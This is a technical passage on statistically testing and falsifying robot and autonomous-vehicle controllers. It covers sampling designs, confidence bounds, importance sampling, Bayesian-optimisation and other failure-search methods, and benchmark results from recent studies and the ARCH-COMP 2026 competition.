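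A low-discrepancy sequence is a fixed list of points that fills the range evenly and can be extended at any time. To build the Halton sequence, for example, the tester writes the run number in base 2 and puts its digits in reverse order after the binary point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on for the first quantity. The second quantity uses base 3, the third base 5, and later ones the following primes. With many quantities, the larger bases can leave gaps in the early coverage. The seventh and eighth quantities use bases 17 and 19, so their values rise together over the first 16 runs, and none of those runs combines a high value of one with a low value of the other. Scrambling the digits at random reduces this problem.

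The runs in a Latin hypercube or a low-discrepancy sequence are not independent, so the confidence bounds below do not strictly apply. The tester can instead repeat the plan several times, randomizing it independently each time, and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results. For example, 200 runs could be split into ten hypercubes of 20.

### Where corners are enough

In the correction loop x′ = (1 − g·k)·x, the multiplier 1 − g·k changes linearly with the gain g. If its absolute value is below 1 at both ends of the gain interval, it is below 1 everywhere between them, so testing the two ends shows whether the loop is stable across the whole interval.

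Kharitonov's theorem, published in 1978, gives a similar result for larger linear systems in continuous time. Such a system has a characteristic polynomial, and it is stable if every root of that polynomial has a negative real part. Suppose each coefficient can lie anywhere in its own interval, independently of the others, and the highest one stays positive. A polynomial with six uncertain coefficients then has 64 corners, but the theorem requires checking only four. Starting from the constant term, they set the coefficients to

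- low, low, high, high
- high, high, low, low
- low, high, high, low
- high, low, low, high

and repeat the pattern as far as necessary. If these four polynomials are stable, so is every other one in the box.

The independence of the coefficients is the weak point, because one physical parameter usually affects several of them. Take the polynomial

s³ + (1 + q)·s² + (1 + q)·s + (0.8 + 3q)

with q between 0 and 1. A cubic with positive coefficients is stable if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the constant term. At q = 0 the product is 1 and the constant is 0.8, and at q = 1 they are 4 and 3.8, so both ends are stable. At q = 0.5 they are 2.25 and 2.3, and the system is unstable. Kharitonov's test would not have approved this system, since the box of coefficients includes a product of 1 with a constant of 3.8. The error comes from testing only the corners of the physical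 parameter.

The theorem does not cover saturation, parameters that change during a run, or nonlinear controllers such as neural networks, and it does not generally carry over to controllers that act in discrete steps. Successful corner runs of a learned controller are therefore evidence about those corners only.

#### A failure in the middle of the range

Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards an obstacle 2 m ahead and must be at least 0.5 m to one side of the centre line when it gets there. Its controller steers it away from the centre line at a sideways speed (in m/s) equal to its current offset (in m), up to 0.5 m/s. A robot that starts 1 m to the left or right passes easily, but one that starts near the centre hardly turns at first. Its offset grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 in the two seconds available, so it hits the obstacle if it starts within 6.8 cm of the centre.

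If the test range runs from 1 m left to 1 m right, the controller passes at both ends. It also passes on a grid of ten evenly spaced starts that includes the ends, because the innermost points are 11 cm from the centre. A grid of eleven would include the centre and reveal the failure. Twenty random starts have about a 25% chance of missing it, and a Latin hypercube of 20 starts has about a 10% chance.

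This kind of failure is common to deterministic controllers whose commands change continuously with position. With such a controller, the offset on arrival also changes continuously with the starting position. It is negative for starts on the left and positive for starts on the right, so some start in between leads straight to the obstacle, unless the robot stops first.

### Changes that fail only in combination

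In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) examined whether testing one change at a time is enough to predict what happens when several changes occur together. They tested six robot-arm models on LIBERO-CTRL, a benchmark built on LIBERO's 40 tasks. For each task they chose ten starting states and assigned each state a fixed set of six changes: a moved camera, different lighting, a shifted arm pose, noise and blur in the images, errors in carrying out commands, and a reworded instruction. They ran these 400 configurations with each change alone and with all six together, at three levels of severity, which made 8,400 runs per model.

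Five of the changes have a numerical size. Sawada and Kasahara divided each parameter's offset by a calibrated scale and set the length of the resulting vector to 2, 4 or 8. At length 8, a change to only one parameter would swing the camera 28° around the scene or make the arm lag by 130 milliseconds.

Because every test used the same configurations, two kinds of changed outcome could be counted. In an emergent failure, the model succeeds under each of the six changes alone but fails under all six together. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six together. Overall success rates would show only the difference between the rates of these two outcomes, which is the net change in success.

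| Model and severity | Emergent failures (%) | Compensated successes (%) | Net change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.50 | 13.75 | +0.25 (−6.00 to +6.51) |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50 | 12.50 | −4.00 (−10.00 to +2.25) |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25 | 13.25 | −7.00 (−13.50 to −0.50) |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75 | 11.75 | −11.00 (−19.50 to −2.75) |

OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes, so 109 of the 400 outcomes differed, but the net change was only one configuration.

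At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed in 52 configurations with all six changes applied together. In 39 of them (75%), it had succeeded under each change alone, so testing one change at a time would not have revealed these failures. Of all the configurations, 88% passed every one-change test, so if the combined failures had occurred at random, about 88% of them would have been in configurations that passed. The one-change tests therefore helped predict which configurations would fail, but only slightly.

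Chance may also explain part of this result, because VLA-JEPA's actions are partly random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 runs for the three models with random actions. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 percentage points and that of compensated successes by at most 2.75. But chance alone would also produce similar totals each time, so ruling it out would require checking whether the same configurations failed in both repetitions. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of these three models, so its 109 changed outcomes are stronger evidence.

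#### Predicting the combined success rate

A common shortcut for estimating the combined success rate is to multiply the success rates under the single changes. For five of the six models, at every severity, the share of configurations that passed all six single tests was higher than this product, because the same configurations tended to fail under several changes. Part of the gap arises because the product counts nominal failures once for each change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.7% of nominal runs, so six harmless changes would give a product of 0.967⁶, or 82%, although the true combined success rate would still be 96.7%.

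Fei and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per combination. They counted two changes as not interacting if one reduces success by the same factor whether or not the other is present. Success under the pairs was consistently lower than it would be without interaction. Testers who want to predict combined success should therefore first divide each rate by the nominal rate, and still expect the prediction to be too high.

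#### Limits of LIBERO-CTRL

The study simulated only one type of arm. The models differ in size, training data and design, so the results do not show why one handles combinations of changes better than another. They also do not show which changes interact, because 56 combinations of two to five changes remain untested. The combined test is also larger than any of its parts, since five changes of length 2 add up to a vector of length 4.5, which is beyond the middle level for a single change.

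The net changes are less stable than the two rates behind them. For π0.5 at middle severity, the repetition gave a net change of −3 points instead of −7. For PredVLA, the smallest model, rewording the instruction alone brought success close to zero, so the combined test could measure almost nothing more.

### What a run of successes shows

If a controller fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

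p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 1.5% for 200 runs, 1% for 299 and 0.1% for 2,995. For large n, 3/n is a good approximation.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the conditions, so passing 200 hand-picked conditions doesn't establish it. The 95% is a property of the method, meaning that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure.

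#### When some runs fail

With k failures, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures have a probability of 5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing controllers whose inner workings the tester cannot see, write it as a quantile of the beta distribution, which most statistics software can compute:

p_max = B₁₋δ(k + 1, n − k)

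where δ is the permitted error, here 0.05. For 3 failures in 200 runs, the measured rate is 1.5% and the upper bound 3.8%. A two-sided interval puts half of the permitted error on each side and runs from 0.31% to 4.3%. Testers should say which kind they report. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, 20 successes in 20 trials give a two-sided lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate. The one-sided bound for the same trials is 86.1%.

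GS and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%:

| Failures seen | Runs needed | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A controller far below the limit needs few runs, while one just below it needs thousands.

#### Stopping early

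Moving down this table during a test, adding runs after each failure until the controller passes, raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 5%, and the tester checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs, the numbers required for zero, one, two and three failures. The chance of passing at one of these checks is about 20%, twice the permitted 10%.

GS and colleagues recommend extending a test only while a pass still looks feasible. This is safe if the tester fixes the final number of runs in advance and stops early only to reject the controller. To stop early for either a pass or a rejection, the tester needs a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one for comparing two robot controllers and reports that it needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard tests with a fixed number of runs.

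#### Several claims from one test

Each additional claim raises the chance that at least one is wrong. GS and colleagues tested controllers at nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise and wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds held. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims, so each bound had to hold with 98.9% confidence.

The correction changed the verdict for one simulated car, which failed in 4.6% of 10,000 nominal runs when the limit was 5%. The upper bound on the failure rate was about 4.9% without the correction, which would have been a pass, but 5.1% with it, so the controller failed the test.

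#### Runs grouped by task

Robot trials often share a task, an operator or a set-up, and then their outcomes are correlated. With m runs per group and a correlation of ρ between runs in the same group, n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. For 400 runs in groups of ten with ρ = 0.3, this is 108. If every run of a task had the same outcome, 400 successes on 40 tasks would count as only 40, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.75% to 7.2%.

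The tester usually does not know ρ. Sawada and Kasahara dealt with this by resampling whole tasks. They drew 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result using all ten configurations of each task drawn. They did this 4,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For OpenVLA-OFT at middle severity, the interval for the net change is about ±6.3 points, compared with ±5.1 if all the configurations were independent. The 400 configurations therefore gave about as much information as 270 independent ones. The method does not work when no run has failed, because no resample can contain a failure and the interval has zero width. In that case, the cautious choice is to count each task as one run.

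#### Controllers with random actions

If each run uses a new condition and a new random seed, the Clopper–Pearson bound needs no correction and covers the failure rate over both conditions and seeds. If the tester repeats each condition several times, the runs for that condition form a group, and the bound needs the correction above.

Running 200 conditions once each gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than running 20 conditions ten times each. Repeats show whether the failures are concentrated in particular conditions. Twenty failures in 200 runs could mean that the controller always fails in two of 20 conditions, or that it fails 10% of the time in all of them. A team would study those two conditions in the first case and the randomness in the controller in the second.

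#### Comparing two controllers

Small tests are especially unreliable for comparisons. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, runs each task ten times and warns that single-task results are uncertain by about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per controller.

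It helps to compare two controllers in the same conditions, because conditions in which both succeed or both fail cancel out. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses this to check whether robots that communicate less do almost as well as robots that share everything. For each version, it counts the scenarios that only that version completes and places a Clopper–Pearson bound on the count. It accepts the version that communicates less if its completion rate is at most five percentage points lower after allowing for uncertainty. The same procedure would suit comparing a controller with its retrained successor.

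### How small a failure region can be

Suppose a controller fails only when each of five quantities lies within a particular 10% of its range. The failure region is then 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of the test range. 200 random runs would have a 0.2% chance of hitting it, and it would take about 300,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. A grid with ten values for each quantity, placed at the centres of ten equal slices of its range, would hit the region with one of its 100,000 points. The same number of random runs would have a 63% chance of hitting it.

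The bound of 1.5% from 200 successful runs remains correct, because 0.001% is well below it. But the tester cannot conclude from it that the range contains no failures. If conditions in service were spread evenly over the range, a fleet making 100,000 runs a day would fail about once a day.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, found this gap in a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. No collisions occurred in 2,000 random runs, which puts the failure rate below 0.15% for that distribution of errors. Two adaptive search methods, described in the next section, were each trained on 1,000 runs and then produced collisions in 300 further runs.

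### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most random runs succeed and add little information. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Let P(w) be the probability of a condition in use and q(w) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) · Σ P(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ)

where the sum includes only the runs that failed and N counts all runs. The ratio P/q is the weight of a run.

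Suppose 1% of cars have a weak battery, and the tester gives one to half of the cars in a test of 1,000 runs. Runs with a weak battery have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 100 of the 500 runs with a weak battery fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2%. A test of the same size with weak batteries in only 1% of runs would produce about two failures, which is too few for a good estimate.

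He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used the method on a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps and hollows. They trained a small network to predict which terrain would make the robot fail and drew that terrain more often. With about 120,000 weighted runs, they estimated a failure rate of 0.036% for the original controller and 0.015% for their improved one. At the original controller's rate, 120,000 ordinary runs would contain about 43 failures, while the weighted test contained at least 681.

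#### When the test distribution misses failures

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) points out that the estimate is correct on average only if q is above zero wherever a failure can occur. If q is above zero but very small in a region where failures can occur, most tests contain no failure from that region and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional test contains one with a very large weight. In the battery example, a single failure among the 500 strong cars would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate and double it.

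This risk is greater when a test has several separate failure regions. Adaptive methods refine q in stages based on the failures found so far, and *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that their estimates become less stable in such cases.

Weights can also grow with the length of a run. If the tester changes the odds of a disturbance at every step, the run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Forty steps with a weight of 1.2 each give the run a weight of nearly 1,500. Delecki and colleagues state that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless q is well designed.

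A useful check is the effective sample size, (ΣWᵢ)²/ΣWᵢ², where Wᵢ are the weights of all the runs. He and colleagues also tested their method on a real arm that puts a banana on a plate, and their 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of only 12.44. They estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original controller, with an interval of 6.2% to 16.7% obtained by resampling the 50 trials. The interval therefore cannot account for any kind of failure that did not occur in those trials.

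#### Limiting the weights

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) caps the weights by mixing two distributions. A share α of the runs comes from the suspected failure region and the rest from the distribution in use. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for α = 0.5.

Weighted outcomes are no longer simple passes and failures, so the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues use one based on the average Z and the variance V of the weighted outcomes, where a successful run counts as zero. With probability 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

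Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·W_max·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where W_max is the cap on the weights. The last term is large in small tests. In the battery example, the estimate is 0.2%, but the 95% bound is about 2%. An ordinary test with two failures in 1,000 runs has a bound of 0.6%. With 200 runs, a cap of 2 and no failures, the weighted bound is 8.7%, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary test. Importance sampling can therefore improve an estimate long before it improves the guarantee.

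Dietrich and colleagues' own tests used far more runs. They started from a set of initial conditions that were safe according to a simplified model, and estimated how often the controller failed from those conditions. For a car that has to brake behind another, the true failure rate was about 0.85%, and the weighted bound approached it much faster than the ordinary one as they added runs. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the gain was small. After a million runs, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one 1.43%, with a true rate of about 1.37%. The region they had learned from earlier runs did not contain all the failures, so they drew only 15% of the runs from it.

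Every weight also depends on P, the assumed frequency of the condition in actual use. If 3% of cars turn out to have weak batteries instead of 1%, the estimate in the battery example rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. The tester can recalculate the estimate from the recorded runs, provided that the controller and the behaviour of each kind of car are unchanged.

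## Searching for the conditions that break the controller

Random sampling makes no use of earlier results. Suppose a car reaches the goal easily at one engine power and only just in time at a slightly lower one. A person would try an even lower power next. Falsification automates this reasoning by treating the test as a minimisation problem:

minimise φ(w) over all w in W

The tester can stop at the first negative value or keep searching for the worst failure. Most search algorithms need only the robustness value of each run, so they work with any controller and simulator. But the value has to fall gradually as conditions approach a failure. If every run scored either 1 or −1, the search would have no trend to follow.

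### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation spends extra computing time on choosing each test, so that it needs fewer of them. This suits simulators that take minutes or hours per run. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. If the simulator has no noise and the robustness values are scaled to a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the predictions for an untested condition w are

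m(w) = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(w) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y lists the robustness values found so far, K holds the assumed correlations between the tested conditions, and k holds those between w and each tested condition. The predicted value is m(w), and σ(w) is its standard deviation, which grows with distance from the tested conditions. Ghosh and colleagues then repeat three steps:

1. Find the condition with the lowest m(w) − b·σ(w), where b is a positive number.
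2. Run the simulator in that condition and compute the robustness value.
3. Add the result to the model.

Step 1 is itself a minimisation, but it uses only the model and costs no simulation.

Suppose a single scaled quantity z can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and conditions a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2). The tester has found a robustness value of 0.9 at z = 0 and 0.1 at z = 4.

| z | Prediction m | Standard deviation σ | m − 2σ | m − 0.2σ |
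|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | −1.04 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | −1.83 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.80 | −1.52 | −0.09 |

With b = 2, the next test is at z = 2, where the model's uncertainty is greatest. With b = 0.2, it is at z = 3, next to the lowest value so far. Raising b therefore shifts the search from refining what is already known towards exploring. If the test at z = 2 gives 0.5, the standard deviation at both remaining points falls to 0.59. The scores with b = 2 then become −0.44 at z = 1 and −0.91 at z = 3, so the next test is at z = 3.

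### A separate model for each predicate

A Gaussian process of the usual kind assumes that the function is smooth. The predicates often are, but the min and max operators that join them create kinks wherever one predicate takes over from another. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit one model to each predicate and combine the models through the formula's tree, which has the predicates as its leaves and the min and max operators as its branching points. For the mountain car, their score for choosing the next test is

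max(l₁, min(l₂, l₃)), where lᵢ = mᵢ − b·σᵢ

Min and max never fall when one of their inputs rises, so replacing each predicate with a lower bound gives a lower bound for the whole rule. If l₁ = −0.5, l₂ = −1.2 and l₃ = 0.2, the score is −0.5.

They illustrate the benefit by minimising

max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65)

for w between 0 and 10. The function has a kink at its minimum, near w = 3.93, where its value is −0.057. It is negative over only 1.6% of the range, so 50 random tests would have about a 54% chance of finding a counterexample. Each of 15 trials began with five random samples and continued for 50 rounds. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the minimum within about five rounds in every trial. With a single model for the maximum, it took more than 35 rounds and failed in five of the 15 trials. The single model was so wrong around the kink that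 the true minimum lay outside its 95% interval.

Using a separate model for each predicate also keeps information that min and max discard. When the weak mountain car from the earlier example fails, its three predicates have the values −2.5, −0.6 and 0.3, but the rule combines them into a single value, −0.6. Separate models learn from all three values instead of just the combined one.

### The reacher and mountain-car experiments

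Ghosh and colleagues compared separate models, a single model and random sampling on two simulated tasks. They gave each method 200 tests and repeated every experiment ten times.

In the reacher task, an arm moving in a plane has to reach a target. The six uncertain quantities were the two coordinates of the goal (±0.2), two shifts in the starting state (±0.1) and two shifts in the starting velocity (±0.005). The controller was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Separate models found the most counterexamples in all ten repeats, and random sampling found none in three of them.

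For the mountain car, they varied all five quantities in w and tested two controllers, one trained with PPO and the other with DDPG, another common algorithm. With separate models, they again found far more counterexamples than with the single model or random sampling. The single model did worse than random sampling on the PPO controller and about as well on the DDPG controller.

The table gives the lowest robustness value, averaged over the ten repeats, with the standard deviation in brackets.

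| Task | Separate models | Single model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −0.1283 (0.0006) | −0.1212 (0.0042) | Not given |
| Mountain car | −0.5435 (0.028) | −0.3902 (0.0621) | −0.04379 (0.0596), as printed |

On the reacher, the worst failure found with separate models was only about 6% more severe. Separate models helped there mainly by producing more counterexamples and more consistent results across repeats.

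The printed value for random sampling on the mountain car, −0.04379, is hard to reconcile with the text. Ghosh and colleagues write that the single model's samples were worse than random ones, but the single model's value of −0.3902 is a much more severe failure. With a standard deviation of 0.0596, the printed value would also suggest that random sampling found no counterexample in some repeats. A misplaced zero is a plausible explanation, because −0.4379 would fit the text and have four decimals like the other means, but only the original results could confirm it. If the value is −0.4379, separate models still do better than random sampling, by about 0.11 instead of 0.50.

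### Combining a cheap and a costly simulator

Many teams have a fast, rough simulator as well as a slow, accurate one. Shahrooei and colleagues use both in one search and model the relationship between them as

φ_costly(w) = η·φ_cheap(w) + gap(w)

where η is a constant fitted to the data and gap(w) is a separate Gaussian process for the remaining difference. A cheap run therefore also improves the predictions for the costly simulator.

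In each round, the algorithm chooses both a condition and a simulator. For every option, it estimates how much the run would reduce uncertainty about where the accurate simulator's minimum lies, and divides this by the run's cost. Shahrooei and colleagues made degraded versions of the accurate simulator by adding noise to its states or rounding them to two decimals. They set the cost of a run at 5 for the accurate simulator and 1 for the degraded ones, without measuring either, so the algorithm chooses the accurate simulator only when the estimated reduction is more than five times that of the best run on a degraded one.

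The table shows the reduction in costly runs compared with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and the average lowest robustness value over ten experiments.

| Task | Fewer costly runs (noise / rounding) | Lowest value, noise | Lowest value, rounding | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 20% / 10% | −0.1023 | −0.1023 | −0.0994 | −0.0980 |
| Mountain car | 24% / 12% | −0.0535 | −0.0535 | −0.0514 | −0.0418 |
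| Lunar lander | 23% / 20% | −0.3616 | −0.4920 | −0.5513 | −0.2910 |

Replacing a run that uses five units of compute with a run that uses one saves four units. If each replacement is one for one, total compute falls by between 8% and 19%, a useful but modest saving. On the lunar lander, ordinary Bayesian optimisation found the most severe failures, so the method that saved compute gave weaker results. The differences on the cart-pole are too small to matter, since even random search came within 5% of the best result.

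A low-fidelity simulator also has to preserve the behaviour that leads to failure. At nominal power, the mountain car's velocity changes by at most 0.004 per step. If the simulator rounded the velocity to two decimals after every step, a car at rest would never move. Shahrooei and colleagues state that they rounded the state variables "of interest", so they may not have rounded the velocity, or they may have rounded only the values passed to the controller. A tester can check a low-fidelity simulator by running the same 20 or so conditions in it and in the high-fidelity simulator, then comparing the robustness values.

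#### Impossible conditions in the count

Papers on falsification often compare methods by the number of counterexamples they find, and impossible conditions inflate this number. If 61% of the cart-pole starts did fail at time zero, random search would find about 18 counterexamples in 30 runs even with a perfect controller. That reading of the range is doubtful, but there is still reason for caution because Shahrooei and colleagues describe finding 20 cart-pole counterexamples in 20 evaluations. When almost every run fails, the count shows little about the search or the controller.

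Impossible conditions cause more trouble for a guided search than for random sampling, because they have low values and the search moves toward low values. The tester can have the search skip starts that already break the rule, and needs to run the slower check with an expert controller only on the counterexamples found.

### Other ways to search

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools from ARCH-COMP's falsification category. Their methods include evolutionary search, reinforcement learning, learned models, Bayesian optimisation and a large language model.

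#### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current condition and runs the controller under the new one. It keeps the change if the robustness value falls. If the value rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search. Early on, when T is large, this lets the search escape shallow local minima.

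Evolutionary methods test conditions in batches. CMA-ES, a widely used one, draws a batch from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the conditions with the lowest values. In the truck tests in the previous section, Warner and colleagues similarly used 1,000 runs to decide where to draw the next 300. Evolutionary methods don't need a smooth function, but they usually take hundreds of runs.

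The ForeSee tool handles differences of scale by combining CMA-ES with a search over the parts of the formula. One gearbox rule requires the car to stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. A run that peaks at 3,100 revolutions per minute passes with a value of at least 100. The speed margin is at most 35, so it doesn't affect that value, and such runs give an ordinary search no information about speed. ForeSee avoids comparing the two units by working on one part of the formula at a time.

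#### Following the gradient

If the tester can compute how each input affects the outcome, the search can move straight towards a violation. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, do this with linear approximations of the closed loop,

dx/dt = A(t)·x + B(t)·w(t)

where x is the state and w(t) an input signal. Standard engineering software can supply A and B without the tester writing out any equations.

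After each run, the method finds the moment t* at which the trajectory comes closest to breaking the rule, and the nearest point z* that would break it. It then solves

dλ/dt = −Aᵀλ, starting from λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*

backwards in time, and changes the input at every moment by a small multiple of −Bᵀλ. In a system with A = −1 and B = 1, λ shrinks by a factor of e for each second before t*, so the method changes the input mostly just before the critical moment. One backward pass gives the direction for the whole signal, however many values it contains.

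Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested this on a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. They gave each method 50 trials of up to 60 seconds.

| Method | Trials with a counterexample | Average simulations | Average lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
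| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

Starting from three constant inputs, gradient steps alone cut the robustness value from about 0.2 to 0.0003 but never below zero, so the search also needed varied starting points. The violations it found were less than 0.4% of the width of the permitted pressure band, and an engineer might well accept them. The method also requires smooth activation functions in the network, so it does not directly suit the many controllers that use piecewise-linear ones.

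#### Reinforcement learning

In adaptive stress testing, the tester trains a second agent to make the controller fail. At each time step, this agent chooses a disturbance, such as the next sensor error. It gets a high reward if the run ends in failure, minus a penalty that grows as its disturbances become less likely, so it searches for the most likely failure. The method suits disturbances that change during a run. For a constant such as the mountain car's power, the agent makes only one decision, so reinforcement learning has little advantage over an ordinary search.

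A reward that arrives only at the end of a run slows learning. CRLFal, which joined ARCH-COMP in 2026, instead gives a reward at each step equal to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation.

#### Learning a model of the machine

Whereas Bayesian optimisation models the robustness value, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) model the machine itself in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. They begin with a run whose input jumps at random between its limits. They then fit a small neural network to the recorded motion to give the state's rate of change, and approximate the network with a formula of limited length. A solver uses the formula to find the input that breaks the rule most severely.

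They always test this input on the original system. If the system passes, the formula was wrong there, so they add the new run to the data and fit again. The solver needs a smooth function, so they replace the maximum of m values with

(1/k)·ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ))

This approximation overestimates the maximum of m values by at most ln(m)/k. With their k = 2, the error can reach 1.15 for ten values. This error can send the search in the wrong direction, but it cannot produce a false counterexample because the test on the system uses the exact rule.

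The test case was a neural network that keeps a magnet at a varying reference height. The method had ten trials for each of three rules, with up to ten runs of the system per trial. It found violations of two rules in every trial, after 3.0 and 2.4 runs on average. It found violations of the third in six trials, after an average of 4.8 runs. For one of the rules, the ForeSee tool had needed 964 runs on average in the 2024 competition and succeeded in six of ten trials.

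This comparison isn't quite fair. Kötz and colleagues took the other tools' figures from the 2024 competition report without repeating the tests, and they let the reference height change at every time step (0.2 seconds for the two easier rules). The 2026 competition rules for that task require at least three time units between jumps or allow only three constant segments. Frequent jumps make it much easier to keep the magnet from settling in time, and the counterexamples they show work this way. However, they excluded counterexamples from runs in which the solver failed to converge, which lowers their success rate. These few tests on one machine show that the idea works, but they don't show that it needs fewer runs under the same rules.

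### The 2026 competition results

In the 2026 competition, each tool had ten trials per requirement and, in most cases, up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Khandait and colleagues also ran plain random sampling. The table shows selected results for inputs in a fixed format. Each entry gives the number of successful trials and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | ForeSee (evolutionary) | GLLMPro (language model) | ConBO-LS (Bayesian) |
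|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Gearbox: stay in first gear for 2.5 s after each shift into it | 10 (21) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) | 10 (10) |
| Gearbox: speed below 50 for 8 s if the engine turns slowly | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Five cars in a line: keep a gap | 10 (37) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
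| Pacemaker: number of beats | 6 (576) | No result | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |
| Magnet: settle near the reference | 4 (358) | No result | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |

Khandait and colleagues do not declare a winner, and their results table supports that decision. CRLFal was fast on the gearbox and the cars but had no results for the magnet or the pacemaker. ForeSee missed a pacemaker failure that random sampling found in six trials.

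GLLMPro gives a language model, GPT-5, the requirement, the names and limits of the inputs, and the results so far, and asks it for new inputs to try. It broke the first requirement with its first input every time. A person who reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed below 120" would also try full throttle without braking. Knowing what the signals mean helped less with the gap rule, where random sampling was faster and more reliable. The model may also have seen these benchmarks in training, since the prompts kept the original signal names and several of the benchmarks have been public for a decade, so a team's own machine would be a harder test.

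A search can fail even when it is guided in the right direction. In ATheNA, another entrant, an engineer adds a hand-written score to the robustness value. For the first requirement, that score rewarded high throttle and low braking, but the tool's simulated annealing failed in all ten trials.

The averages leave out failed trials, so they make tools that succeed only sometimes look better than they are. ConBO-LS split one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a machine's requirements, so its figures understate what Bayesian optimisation could do with 1,500 simulations for each requirement.

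The random column may be the most useful one for a tester. Random sampling broke four of these six requirements in at least six trials. It takes little work to set up, and its runs can also be used to bound the failure rate, so it makes sense to run it first and compare any more sophisticated search against it.

### When w has many dimensions

Bayesian optimisation usually becomes harder as w gains dimensions, because a few hundred tests leave most of the range far from any tested condition. Ghosh and colleagues still used it on the braking car with 100 uncertain sensor readings. They ran each method ten times, with 250 tests per run. Searching all 100 dimensions found the most counterexamples, searching a smaller space of random combinations of the readings found fewer, and random sampling found the fewest. The lowest robustness value averaged −0.0138 for the full search and −0.0067 for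 random sampling.

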